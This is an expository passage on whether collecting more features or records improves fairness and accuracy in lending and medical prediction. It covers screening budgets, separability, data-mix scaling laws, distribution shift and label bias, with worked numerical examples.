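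Recent methods gain more accuracy from each fact acquired. In *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, Meng, Ding and colleagues (2026) use the outcome and all the hidden facts, which are available during training, to rank the facts in each training case by how much revealing each one would change the model's error. They then train a second model to imitate this ranking using only what a decision-maker would see at that point. On medical data and a standard benchmark, the second model achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost of acquiring the facts.

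Much of the benefit comes from spending more on some people than on others. *AFABench* (2025), the benchmark Meng and colleagues used, distinguishes a hard budget, which caps the cost for each person, from a soft one, which charges for every fact but sets no binding cap. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) explains that the best soft-budget policy can never do worse than a hard-budget one at the same average cost, because it can save money on easy cases and spend it on hard ones.

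These methods are designed to maximize accuracy across everyone, so they buy facts where those facts improve it most, which may or may not be in group B. If the available facts are uninformative about B's members, these methods will spend the money on group A.

### Paying for screening out of the loan budget

*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) models a lender that pays for screening and loans from the same budget, so spending more on learning about applicants leaves less to lend. The lender is a public agency or similar body that wants its loans to do as much good as possible, measured in dollars of utility. It chooses which applicants to screen, pays a fixed price for each, and then decides who gets a loan.

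In one example, 13 people apply for loans from a lender that has $2,000. Each loan costs $400 and each screening costs $50. Five applicants have rich credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected utility of $750. The other eight have no formal history, and a loan to any of them has an expected utility of $500. Screening one of these eight would show whether a loan to that person is worth $1,000 or nothing, each equally likely.

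| | Screen nobody | Screen the eight without histories |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on screening | $0 | 8 × $50 = $400 |
| Spent on loans | 5 × $400 = $2,000 | 4 × $400 = $1,600 |
| Who gets loans | The five with histories | About four of the eight without |
| Expected utility | 5 × $750 = $3,750 | 4 × $1,000 = $4,000 |

Screening gives a better result with one fewer loan. The lender may find three or five good applicants among the eight, so it keeps to its budget only on average.

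The result depends on the price of screening. Lending to someone with a history yields $750 for $400, or $1.88 per dollar. Screening someone without a history costs $50, and half of the time the lender then makes a $400 loan. The lender therefore spends $250 on average for an expected utility of $500, or $2 per dollar. If screening cost more than about $67, the lender would do better to screen nobody, and none of the eight would get a loan.

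With many applicants and different chances of repayment, the lender can't work this out by hand. Cai and colleagues prove that, once it has chosen whom to screen, it can't do better than lending to everyone whose estimated utility is above a threshold, which may differ between groups. For any given thresholds, the best choice of whom to screen is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly:

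maximize Σ [pᵢqᵢeᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)oᵢμᵢ]

subject to Σ [pᵢ(s + qᵢc) + (1 − pᵢ)oᵢc] ≤ budget

Here the lender chooses pᵢ, the probability of screening applicant i. If it screens the applicant, qᵢ is the chance that the result puts them above the threshold, and eᵢ is the average utility of lending to them in that case. If it doesn't screen them, μᵢ is the expected utility of a loan, and oᵢ is 1 if they are above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Screening costs s and a loan costs c. The lender solves this for many possible thresholds and keeps the best answer.

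In the example, a threshold of $800 excludes all 13 applicants unless screening raises them above it. At this threshold, each of the eight has q = 0.5 and e = $1,000, so screening one costs $250 and adds $500 of utility. The budget covers all eight. In general, the people worth screening are those near the threshold, because the result could change the decision about them.

The lender can also require a minimum utility for each group. Cai and colleagues tested this on the German credit data, targeting the 28% of people who did not own their homes. Of these, 60% were creditworthy, compared with 74% of homeowners. Before screening, the lender knew only the 60% rate for non-owners. For $100, it could screen one of them and get an estimate of that person's chance of repaying, based on all the facts in the dataset. It already had this estimate for every homeowner. Each loan cost $1,000, and the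 budget was $150,000. A repaid loan added $1,000 of utility, and a default subtracted $200.

When at least $50,000 of utility had to come from loans to the targeted group, the highest total utility was $102,000 without screening and $119,000 with it. Without screening, a loan to this group is worth $520 on average (0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $200), so reaching $50,000 takes about 96 of the 150 loans. With screening, the lender can find people in the group whose loans are worth much more, which leaves more money for loans to others.

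The 17% gain is probably optimistic, because Cai and colleagues created the information gap by hiding everything about the targeted group and treated the model's estimates as the true chances. In tests on artificial data, screening helped when it was cheap or informative, and it helped more as the minimum for the targeted group rose. The lender also needs to know in advance how much screening tends to reveal, and Cai and colleagues suggest learning this from a small random sample.

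They rejected equal error rates as the goal because earlier research had found that equalizing error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. A minimum utility directly guarantees each group some benefit. It resembles the minimum rates that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose, but it doesn't limit errors. A group could receive its $50,000 while the lender still turned away many of the group's good borrowers.

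*The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) derives a simple rule for splitting a budget between screening and giving. Suppose a charity offers $400 grants to families in need and can find out for $50 whether a family really is in need. If a family has a 95% chance of being in need, an unchecked grant wastes $20 on average, less than the cost of the check. At 70%, it wastes $120, so the check is worth buying. The break-even point is

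1 − 50/400 = 87.5%

The charity should give directly to families above 87.5% and use what remains to check others. If it can't afford to help all the families above 87.5%, it should check nobody. A small budget would then go entirely to families whose need is already well documented, and an under-measured group might get nothing unless the charity set a minimum for it.

Sometimes expanding a programme does more good than improving its predictions. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies agencies that use a model to choose whom to check on. Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of jobseekers, has enough staff to check on 20% of all jobseekers, and uses a model that explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. Under the paper's formula, which assumes normally distributed outcomes and errors, the agency would find about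 44% of the worst-off fifth. With a model that explains 35%, it would find 49%. With the old model and enough staff to check on 30% of jobseekers, it would find 58%.

The same pattern appeared in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. Better prediction was the more effective option mainly when a model explained almost none or almost all of the variation. But in that setting, checking on someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, whereas a bank loses money on every bad loan. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) also considers costs, using the example of a poverty programme in Ethiopia where surveying a household costs $13 and a transfer costs $100. It finds that the programme should expand surveys and transfers together as its budget grows.

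### When does a new variable help?

A bank can spend a lot on facts that don't improve its predictions. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, give an exact condition for when a new variable helps, in terms of how well the recorded facts separate people with different outcomes. They measure this separability by Chernoff information:

C = −min over u between 0 and 1 of log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

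P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the facts x among a group's defaulters and repayers, respectively. The sum is over all possible values of x and becomes an integral for continuous scores. If the two distributions are identical, C is 0 and the facts don't help distinguish defaulters from repayers. The less the distributions overlap, the larger C is.

In their example, scores follow normal curves with a variance of 1. In group A, defaulters average 0 and repayers average 4. In group B, the averages are 1 and 4. For such curves, separability is the squared distance between the averages divided by 8, which gives 2 for group A and 9/8 for group B. If each group has as many repayers as defaulters, the best cutoff for each group is halfway between its averages, and the bank misclassifies about 2.3% of group A and 6.7% of group B.

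Dutta and colleagues prove that a new variable increases a group's separability if and only if it is related to the outcome among members of the group whose existing data are the same. For example, annual rent adds nothing if monthly rent is already on file. A variable that differs between groups A and B also adds nothing for B if it has the same distribution among B's repayers and defaulters.

If a new variable also follows normal curves with a variance of 1, and is independent of the old score among people with the same outcome, the squared distances between the two outcomes' averages add. Dutta and colleagues try a variable whose averages are 1 apart, which raises group B's separability from 9/8 to (9 + 1)/8 = 5/4. To match group A's separability of 2, the averages would have to be √7, or about 2.65, apart, because (9 + 7)/8 = 2.

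| Facts about group B | Separability | Error rate at the best cutoff | False positive rate if B's false negative rate must match A's 2.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old score only | 9/8 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| Plus a variable with averages 1 apart | 5/4 | 5.7% | 12.3% |
| Plus a variable with averages 2.65 apart | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The last column shows the tradeoff required for equal opportunity. With the old score alone, the bank could give B the same false negative rate as A only by approving 15.9% of B's defaulters. Adding the weak variable reduces this tradeoff a little, and adding the strong one removes it.

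Closing the gap completely requires a new variable almost as informative as the score the bank already has. It would have to be even more informative if the two are correlated, as rent and credit card payments probably are. If the strong variable had a correlation of 0.5 with the old score among people with the same outcome, separability would reach only 1.34.

The bank could also collect the new variable for everyone, which avoids asking more of group B than of group A. If the strong variable worked equally well in A, A's error would fall to 0.8%. B's would still be 2.3%, but the gap would shrink from 4.4 points to 1.5.

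The theorem assumes that the bank knows the distributions exactly, as if it had unlimited records. With 200 records from B, a model may not learn to use a variable that would help in principle.

### Valuing a variable before buying it

The bank can sometimes estimate a variable's worth before collecting any data. *An Instrumental Value for Data Production and its Application to Data Pricing* (2024) bases the value of data on the process that would produce them and on what the buyer already knows. Under this measure, accurate data can be worth little if they repeat what the buyer knows or describe people the buyer doesn't serve. For instance, a bank that already sees rent payments in its applicants' accounts should pay little for landlords' records.

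Which data is valuable also depends on the kind of fairness the bank wants. *FairBED* (Hedman, Alger and colleagues, 2026) scores a plan for gathering data by how much it would reveal about the outcome, minus a penalty for how much of a link it would reveal between the outcome and a sensitive attribute such as race. Models trained on data gathered this way balanced fairness and accuracy better than models trained on data gathered at random. The penalty makes sense when the link comes from an injustice that the model should not repeat. But it could be a problem if a missed winter payment means less in group B than in group A, because the bank needs to learn that link.

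*Data-IQ* (Seedat, Bica and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, looks at how a model behaves with and without a variable. It saves copies of the model at several stages of training, records the probability P that each copy gives to a person's true outcome, and averages P(1 − P) over the copies. The average is highest, at 0.25, if P stays at 50% throughout, and is about 0.05 if P stays at 95%. People with high averages are "ambiguous", and they tend to be people whose files look alike but whose outcomes differ. Adding a useful variable should reduce their share.

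Seedat and colleagues tested this on records of seriously ill hospital patients by adding variables one at a time, from the least to the most correlated with the outcome. The share of ambiguous patients fell, most noticeably when they added the important variables. Adding more patients did not reduce that share and could increase it, since a larger dataset contains more people with matching files. They also tried group DRO on four medical datasets, where it raised accuracy for ambiguous patients from 57.5% to 70.1% on one but by less than half a percentage point on the other three. They conclude that better variables would usually help more than a different training method.

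A bank using this measure should calculate the share separately for each group and use the same cutoff for "ambiguous" for all groups. The paper's formula sets the cutoff at the median, which would make at least half of all cases ambiguous, yet the paper reports datasets in which up to 70% of cases are easy.

The hospital test used variables that were already in the dataset. To test a new variable, the bank would need a pilot. Suppose it obtains rent histories for enough past borrowers to train a new model, and for another 100 from group B to test it on. The old model is wrong about 30 of the 100. The new one corrects 15 of those mistakes and makes 5 new ones, so the error rate falls by 10 points, with a standard error of about 4. The true improvement could be anywhere from 1 to 19 points. That might be enough to justify a larger pilot, but not to decide how much to pay for rent histories.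 The bank should also deliberately select people from group B for the pilot, because a random 100 of its 1,200 applicants would include only about 17 from that group.

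## Does more data about a group improve predictions for that group?

The bank could gather records of more people from group B instead of asking each applicant for more facts. Whether its predictions for B improve depends on where the new records come from and whether they replace records of A. The bank could add records of 1,200 of its own borrowers from B to the 10,400 records it has. It could keep the total fixed and replace 1,200 of A's records with records from B. Or it could buy records of 1,200 members of B from a lender in another region. Researchers have tested all three approaches, and a good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others.

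### More records or a larger share

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, extended Chen and colleagues' learning curve so that a group's error depends on two counts:

error of group g ≈ σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of records from the group, and n is the number from all groups. The first term is the error that only records from the group can reduce. The second is the error that records from any group can reduce, and δ is the error that remains however many records are collected.

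For example, suppose a model predicts how much of a loan each borrower will repay. Each fact in a borrower's file has the same effect on repayment in groups A and B, but B's members repay slightly more than A's members with identical files. Records from either group help estimate these effects, but estimating the size of that difference requires records from B.

If σ² = 1, τ² = 2, p = q = 0.5 and δ = 0.10 for both groups, the bank's options compare as follows:

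| | B's error | A's error |
|---|---|---|
| Now (10,000 records from A, 400 from B) | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Add 1,200 records from B | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Replace 1,200 of A's records with B's | 14.5% | 13.0% |
| Add 1,200 records from A | 16.9% | 12.8% |

Adding records from B and replacing A's records with B's help B almost equally here, because A has so many records that losing 1,200 hardly matters. If σ were zero for B, only the total number of records would matter, and B would gain as much from A's records as from its own. An experiment that varied only B's share would then show no effect, even though more data would help.

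Rolf and colleagues also worked out which mix of a fixed total gives the lowest average error over the whole population. If γ_g is a group's share of the population, its best share of the records is

(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1)) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all groups

Group B makes up 17% of the bank's applicants. With the values above, it should make up 25% of the records, or 35% if σ² were twice as large for B as for A. A small group gets more than its population share because a group's first records reduce error more than later ones. Even a bank that cares only about its average error has a reason to over-sample B. The limit δ does not appear in the formula, so a group whose files are merely uninformative gets no extra records.

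To test the scaling law, Rolf and colleagues trained models on many different mixes of two groups from each of five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions of older and younger patients, reviews of history and fantasy books, online students with more and less education, and men and women in the Adult dataset. Average error stayed much the same over a wide range of mixes, while each group's own error could change considerably. A designer can therefore often reduce one group's error without raising the average much. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group's share was tiny, but they helped less than a better mix did.

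The fitted curves followed the overall trends, but the groups differed widely. Ten times as many records would cut the first term of the formula by about two-thirds for the animal photographs, but by only 4% for women in Adult. A curve that flat is hard to tell from a permanent limit. The fit put the lower limit on women's error at zero, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The formula for the best mix also assumes that every group has the same exponents, but the fitted exponents often differed.

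The law can still be useful for planning. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, then used it to choose the mix for a new training set. On average, this mix gave a lower worst-group error than equal shares or population shares, without raising the overall error. But the recommendations varied greatly across ten random pilots, with the share for one genre ranging from almost 0 to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from almost 0 to 82% for a set of 40,000.

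Shekhar and colleagues found that the best mix of data is often uneven. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) later reported that many unbalanced mixes of Waterbirds images also gave test accuracy at least as high as a perfectly balanced mix.

### Why some groups gain little from a larger share

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* looks for a way to predict which groups benefit. Its researchers used handwritten digits that they had coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not. They divided each dataset into pairs of groups in several ways, such as men and women, or frontal and side X-rays. For each pair, they

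1. trained a model on a random part of the dataset,
2. made 11 further training sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points,
3. trained the model further on each set, and
4. fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share rose.

On the three real datasets, the slopes ran from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by about 14 percentage points as a group goes from none of the new training data to all of it. The table gives some of the average changes, in percentage points:

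| Dataset and groups | Retraining the whole model | Retraining only the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, by source of the image | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Comments, by whether they mention sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Skin lesions, by sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| X-rays, frontal or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, by sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X-rays, white or non-white patients | −0.3 | −0.2 |

Even the larger effects are modest for a realistic change in a group's share of the data. If the gain is 12.9 points over the full range, raising the share from 10% to 20% would add about 1.3 points, though the effect was often stronger near the extremes. For the skin lesions, changes of about a point also mean little, because splitting patients at random gave a change of −1.0.

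The effects are small partly because the first round of training included people from every group, so even at a share of 0%, the model had already been trained on some people from the group. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss changed about ten times as steeply as when they retrained only the last layer.

Three commonly assumed predictors of which groups would benefit most were unreliable. A group's initial share of the data did not significantly predict its gain in any of the three real datasets. A rare group may resemble a common one closely enough for the model to learn the relevant patterns from the common one. Low initial accuracy predicted larger gains for comments (a correlation of 0.93) and to some extent for X-rays (0.52), but not for skin lesions (0.06). Low accuracy may come from noise, which a larger share cannot remove. The third predictor was class imbalance,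 meaning that one outcome is much rarer than the other within a group. Changing such a group's share also changes how common each outcome is in the training data. Class imbalance predicted the gains closely for comments but not for the other two datasets.

The researchers instead propose the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its last layer makes the decision from those numbers. According to the hypothesis, records from either group are equally useful if good borrowers in A and B have similar representations and defaulters in both groups do too. If the representations differ between the groups, the model needs records from B to predict well for B.

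The coloured digits are a simple example, in which the model had to say whether a digit was odd or even. Red and green digits had similar representations, and changing their shares of the data hardly affected accuracy. The representations of digits below 5 and digits from 5 up were about twice as far apart, and accuracy on each of these groups dropped sharply as its share fell. Both pairs had the same initial shares, accuracy and balance of odd and even digits, so none of the three common guesses could have predicted the difference.

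A theorem supports one direction of the hypothesis. Suppose the bank keeps the representations fixed and trains two last layers on different mixes of A and B. Let ε be the largest difference, among people with the same outcome, between the probabilities that a member of A and a member of B have a representation in any given region. A last layer approves everyone in some region. If it approves 80% of all good borrowers, it must approve within ε of 80% of B's good borrowers, and the same reasoning applies to defaulters. B's accuracy is therefore within ε of overall accuracy under either layer, which gives

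difference in B's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for repayers and defaulters. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by half a point, B's accuracy can differ by at most 4.5 points. The theorem does not show that a group with a very different representation will benefit from a larger share.

In the experiments, groups whose representations were further apart tended to be more affected by their share of the data, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when the researchers retrained the whole model or started from scratch. However, the researchers measured distance more roughly than the theorem requires. They compared the groups on one number of the representation at a time and averaged the results, which can understate how different the full representations are.

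They also trained an X-ray model to keep the groups' representations closer together. Its accuracy stopped depending on the groups' shares, as the hypothesis predicts. But the dependence had been only 1 point, and overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%. The model may have become insensitive to their shares because it had lost useful information about everyone.

Results were more encouraging in a practical test, in which the researchers took two large models that others had trained on over a million medical images. Before training the models further, they measured the separation between groups, which was greatest for the type of X-ray procedure and the view. Balancing the training data by these two attributes raised group accuracy by 2 to 3 points, while balancing by sex or race made little difference.

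These experiments all kept the total number of records fixed, so every record added for one group replaced a record from another. A slope of zero may mean only that records from both groups are equally useful. The study leaves the effect of increasing the total to future work, so its results are no reason to turn down a larger sample.

### Two surprises in medical images

In *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024) trained models to outline organs in CT scans, using two public collections covering 1,582 people in total. For each collection, they trained one model only on men and another only on women, using the same number of scans for each, and tested both models on both sexes.

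In one collection, the model trained on women scored about 6% lower on men's kidneys than the model trained on men. The model trained on men showed no such drop on women's kidneys. In the other collection, the model trained only on men did 1.25% better on women's left kidneys than the model trained only on women, a small but significant difference.

Čevora and colleagues suggest that variety in the images matters more than the patients' sex. In the first collection, men's kidneys varied more in volume than women's, with standard deviations of 80 and 69 millilitres. The men's scans may have covered more of the shapes and sizes that the model needed to learn. If so, a hospital might improve the model more by collecting scans of unusual kidneys than by meeting a quota for each sex. But the evidence is a correlation across a few groups, and other differences between the patients could explain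 it.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, trained models on chest X-rays of which 0%, 50% or 100% were of women. The share of women greatly affected predictions for some diseases. But for collapsed lungs, a model trained on the NIH collection predicted better for men even when all its training images were of women. In the CheXpert collection, the pattern was reversed.

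Cropping the breasts out of the images did not close the gaps, which counts against the theory that breast tissue causes them by obscuring women's lungs. Weng and colleagues then trained models to detect collapsed lungs on each collection and tested them on both. Large gaps appeared only when they tested on NIH images, whichever collection they had trained on. Something about the NIH images or their labels therefore seems to cause the gap, so more training images of women would probably not remove it.

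### Records from somewhere else

A bank or hospital that has used all its own records often has to get more from another institution. Those records may follow a different pattern, a problem called distribution shift. For example, 8 of the bank's 40 borrowers in B who missed a winter payment defaulted. Suppose that 60 of 120 such borrowers defaulted in the other lender's region, where few people do seasonal work.

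| | Estimated default rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own 40 borrowers | 20% | 6 points |
| All 160 borrowers | 42.5% | 4 points |

The combined estimate looks more precise, but it is probably much too high for the bank's own customers.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* studies this conflict between larger samples and distribution shift. Irene Chen, who had argued for data collection in 2018, is one of its three authors. They used records from 12 US hospitals to predict which intensive-care patients would die. For each hospital, they trained one model on 1,500 of its own patients and another on those patients plus 1,500 from one of the other hospitals. They then tested both models on 400 patients from the first hospital.

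Adding patients from hospital 443 raised the AUC by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another. The drop could easily be due to chance, because only 5 to 10% of patients died at most of these hospitals, which is 20 to 40 deaths in a test of 400 patients.

A test on census data gives stronger evidence of harm. The researchers trained models to predict the incomes of people in South Dakota, first on 4,000 records from that state and then with 12,000 more from California. Adding the California records lowered accuracy in South Dakota by 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for four of the five kinds of model. Accuracy for the worst-off racial group fell by a similar amount. The fifth kind, a boosting method called XGBoost, showed no such fall. Accuracy rose on a test set drawn from both states, so whether the added records helped depended on which population the model was meant to serve.

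Adding patients had an erratic effect on accuracy for the worst-off group in the hospital data. When the researchers added patients from the three hospitals most similar to hospital 443, worst-group accuracy there rose from 58% to 83%. Doing the same for hospital 199 lowered it from 75% to 50%. These groups were probably very small. In a group of 12 patients, a rise from 58% to 83% means three more correct predictions.

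Distribution shift between hospitals can do harm even when the model will serve both. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on chest X-rays from one hospital, added X-rays from a second, and tested on both. They measured accuracy separately for patients with and without a disease at each hospital, which gave four groups. In 43% of 108 settings, adding the second hospital's images reduced worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four. When they held the total number of images fixed, the figure was 51%.

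Compton and colleagues attribute this to diseases being more common in some collections than in others. Pneumonia appeared in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another. A model can often identify which hospital an image came from, and it may then treat signs of the hospital as signs of the disease. This raises accuracy for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other, but lowers it for everyone else. Accuracy followed this pattern in 37 of the 47 settings where it fell for the worst group. Dropping images to equalize disease rates often helped, but not always.

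A bank could make the same mistake if it bought most of B's records from a lender with many defaults. The model might learn that the other lender's way of recording accounts predicts default.

Removing a data source sometimes improves predictions. In the skin-lesion data, Rolf and colleagues left out one study that supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all 7,401 showing benign lesions. The AUC on patients from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

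### What to measure before collecting

Before buying more records, the bank can test which group's records help most by training the model without some of those it already has. With the values in the first table, dropping half of A's records (5,000) would raise B's error from 17.0% to 17.7%, while dropping half of B's (only 200) would raise it to 19.1%. Adding records from B would then reduce B's error much more than adding the same number from A. If both changes had the same effect per record, the bank could buy whichever records were cheaper. The bank would have to repeat the test on many random splits, because differences this small are hard to detect in a few hundred people.

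If the bank uses a neural network, it can also measure how far apart the groups' representations are. It should compare that distance with the distances it gets by randomly splitting the data into groups of the same sizes, since small samples make any two groups look more different than they are.

Sample-size formulas can show how much a larger sample would reduce the uncertainty in predictions. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, plan medical studies around the precision of each person's predicted risk. Fisher's information measures how precisely a model's parameters can be estimated from the data. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to continuous outcomes in the third part of the same work. A hospital could use such calculations to check whether a planned study would leave one group with much less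 precise predictions than another. But a precise prediction can still be wrong if the new records come from a different population.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* proposes a test of how similar another source's records are to the bank's own. The bank trains a second model to predict whether a record came from its own files or the other lender's, then averages the probability that this model gives to "other lender" for the other lender's records. A score near 50% means the model can hardly distinguish the two sources, and a score near 100% means they are very different. Scores based on 100 records had a correlation of 0.97 with scores based on 2,000, so a lender could offer a small sample for testing before any sale.

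The score is only a rough guide. When one hospital's training data was replaced with another's, the score's correlation with the change in AUC was −0.30, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in the patients' age, sex, race or death rates did not significantly predict the change. Adding data from three hospitals chosen using the score to hospital 199's own data raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855. Adding data from the three least similar hospitals lowered it to 0.826.

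The score was also designed to predict accuracy for all patients together. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) applied it to individual ethnic groups and found that it did not predict which groups would gain. Neither did a group's share or number of patients in the new source.

The bank should therefore also buy a trial batch, retrain the model with and without it, and compare the two versions on its own customers in group B. It should also compare the batch's default rate with its own, since a large gap could lead the model to learn differences between lenders instead of differences between borrowers. Like the pilot for rent histories, a trial of 100 or 200 records will usually be too small to measure a modest improvement, but it can reveal a badly mismatched source.

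## What if the recorded outcomes are themselves biased?

All of these tests compare the model's predictions with the recorded outcomes, so they are reliable only if the records are correct. Suppose the bank's staff give borrowers in group A a few weeks' grace after a missed payment but record a default against borrowers in group B straight away. Some people in B who went on to repay in full will appear in the data as defaulters. A model trained on these records will underestimate how likely members of B are to repay, but its predictions will look accurate when the bank tests them against the same records.

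Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded outcome and the outcome of interest that differs between groups. If Ỹ is the recorded outcome, Y* the outcome of interest and G the group, the labels are biased when

P(Ỹ = Y* | G = A) ≠ P(Ỹ = Y* | G = B)

For example, the bank's records might be right for 98% of group A and 90% of group B. The formula misses some harmful cases. Its two sides are equal if the records are wrong for 10% of each group, even when the errors always favour A and always count against B. Nobody can detect label bias from the records alone, because Y* depends on what the bank wants to know.

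Li and colleagues distinguish three sources:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct gap | The record measures something other than the outcome of interest | A college uses grades as a stand-in for a student's success |
| Measurement bias | The record measures the right thing, but less accurately for one group | Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, miss dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients |
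| Human labelling bias | The people who assign the labels judge one group differently | Annotators mark harmless tweets in African American English as offensive |

The sources of bias can overlap. A firm that uses past promotions as a measure of skill is substituting a different quantity for the one it cares about, and its managers' prejudices may also have affected who was promoted.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

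Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to find those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm of this kind, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs would cost the most.

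The score was close to unbiased as a prediction of cost but badly biased as a prediction of health. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cutoff for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than white patients with the same scores.

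The two results fit together because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to get, even for people with insurance, and that distrust and doctors' biases also contributed. To estimate the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. In this simulation, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

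More records of the same kind could not have fixed this. Suppose two patients are equally sick, but the white patient will cost $8,000 and the Black patient $6,200. A model trained on few records may estimate both costs badly. A model trained on millions will estimate them closely, and will therefore rank the Black patient as less in need. A learning curve would not reveal the problem, because it measures error against the same recorded costs. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores.

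Adding more facts about each patient can even make the problem worse. Someone who lives far from a hospital may go less often and so cost less. Adding distance to the model would then improve its predictions of cost but move some sick people further down the list. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when labels are biased, adding variables can make predictions of the true outcome less accurate.

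### When the gap shrinks only on paper

Li and colleagues tested what happens when someone buys more labels without noticing that they are biased. They compared five ways of choosing whom to label: fair active learning, two forms of adaptive sampling, uncertainty sampling (picking the cases the model is least sure about), and random sampling. They trained the models only on biased labels, then evaluated them against both biased labels and better ones.

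The first experiment used the Adult income data. Li and colleagues supposed that income was a stand-in for another quantity, such as the income a person's skills deserve. They simulated the true labels by changing randomly chosen women's labels from low to high income until the share of high earners among women rose from about 10% to 30%, the same as among men. Each method started with the recorded labels of five men and five women and acquired one more at a time, up to a limit of 200.

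With fair active learning, the model appeared less accurate for men when measured against the recorded labels, and the gap appeared to be shrinking. Measured against the simulated true labels, the model was less accurate for women and the gap was growing. The other four methods gave similar results. The same problem affected false negative rates. Women started with the lower rate according to the recorded labels, and the gap had closed after about 80 purchases, but the true labels showed that women started with the higher rate and the gap widened.

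Biased records can make the wrong group look disadvantaged. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is wrong about 10% of women according to the records, but about 30% according to the true labels. If the same model is wrong about 20% of men, men will look worse off, and a method that buys labels for the worst-off group will spend the budget on men.

In the second experiment, a model had to classify 1,471 tweets as offensive or not. About ten online workers had labelled each tweet. Li and colleagues kept only the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets. They took the correct labels from an earlier majority vote by workers who were told to consider the context. Each method started with 10 labels and added 10 more in each of 60 rounds.

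When uncertainty sampling was scored against the biased labels, accuracy was lower on the other tweets and the gap shrank towards zero. Against the better labels, accuracy was lower on tweets in African American English and the gap grew. In both experiments, uncertainty sampling looked like the fairest of the five methods by the biased labels but was the least fair by the better ones.

Both settings were deliberately severe. Li and colleagues describe their choice of tweet labels as a worst case. In the Adult simulation, they switched the labels of about 20% of all women at random, so any model would be wrong about at least roughly 20% of women, even if it learned from true labels. Some of the growing gap may therefore come from the model getting better at predicting men's incomes. The experiments show that a measured gap can shrink while the true gap grows, but not how often this happens.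 Li and colleagues do not conclude that collecting data is futile.

### A constraint that corrects for biased records

Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that if the records are biased against one group, a fairness constraint can make the model more accurate about what really happens. This counters the usual objection that such constraints make models less accurate.

They assume that group A's records are correct and that the best possible rule approves the same share of each group. This rule is wrong about a share η of the people it approves and the same share of those it rejects, in both groups. Group B makes up a share r of the population, and three things can go wrong with its records:

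- A person who repaid stays in the data only with probability β₊.
- A person who defaulted stays in the data only with probability β₋.
- A person who repaid and stayed in the data appears as a defaulter with probability ν.

Suppose the bank has records of 900 people from A and 300 from B. The best rule approves half of each group, and η is 20%. The bank has recorded half of B's repayers as defaulters, though nobody is missing from the data.

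| Group B | Really repaid | Recorded as repaid | Recorded as defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 people the best rule approves | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 150 people the best rule rejects | 30 | 15 | 135 |

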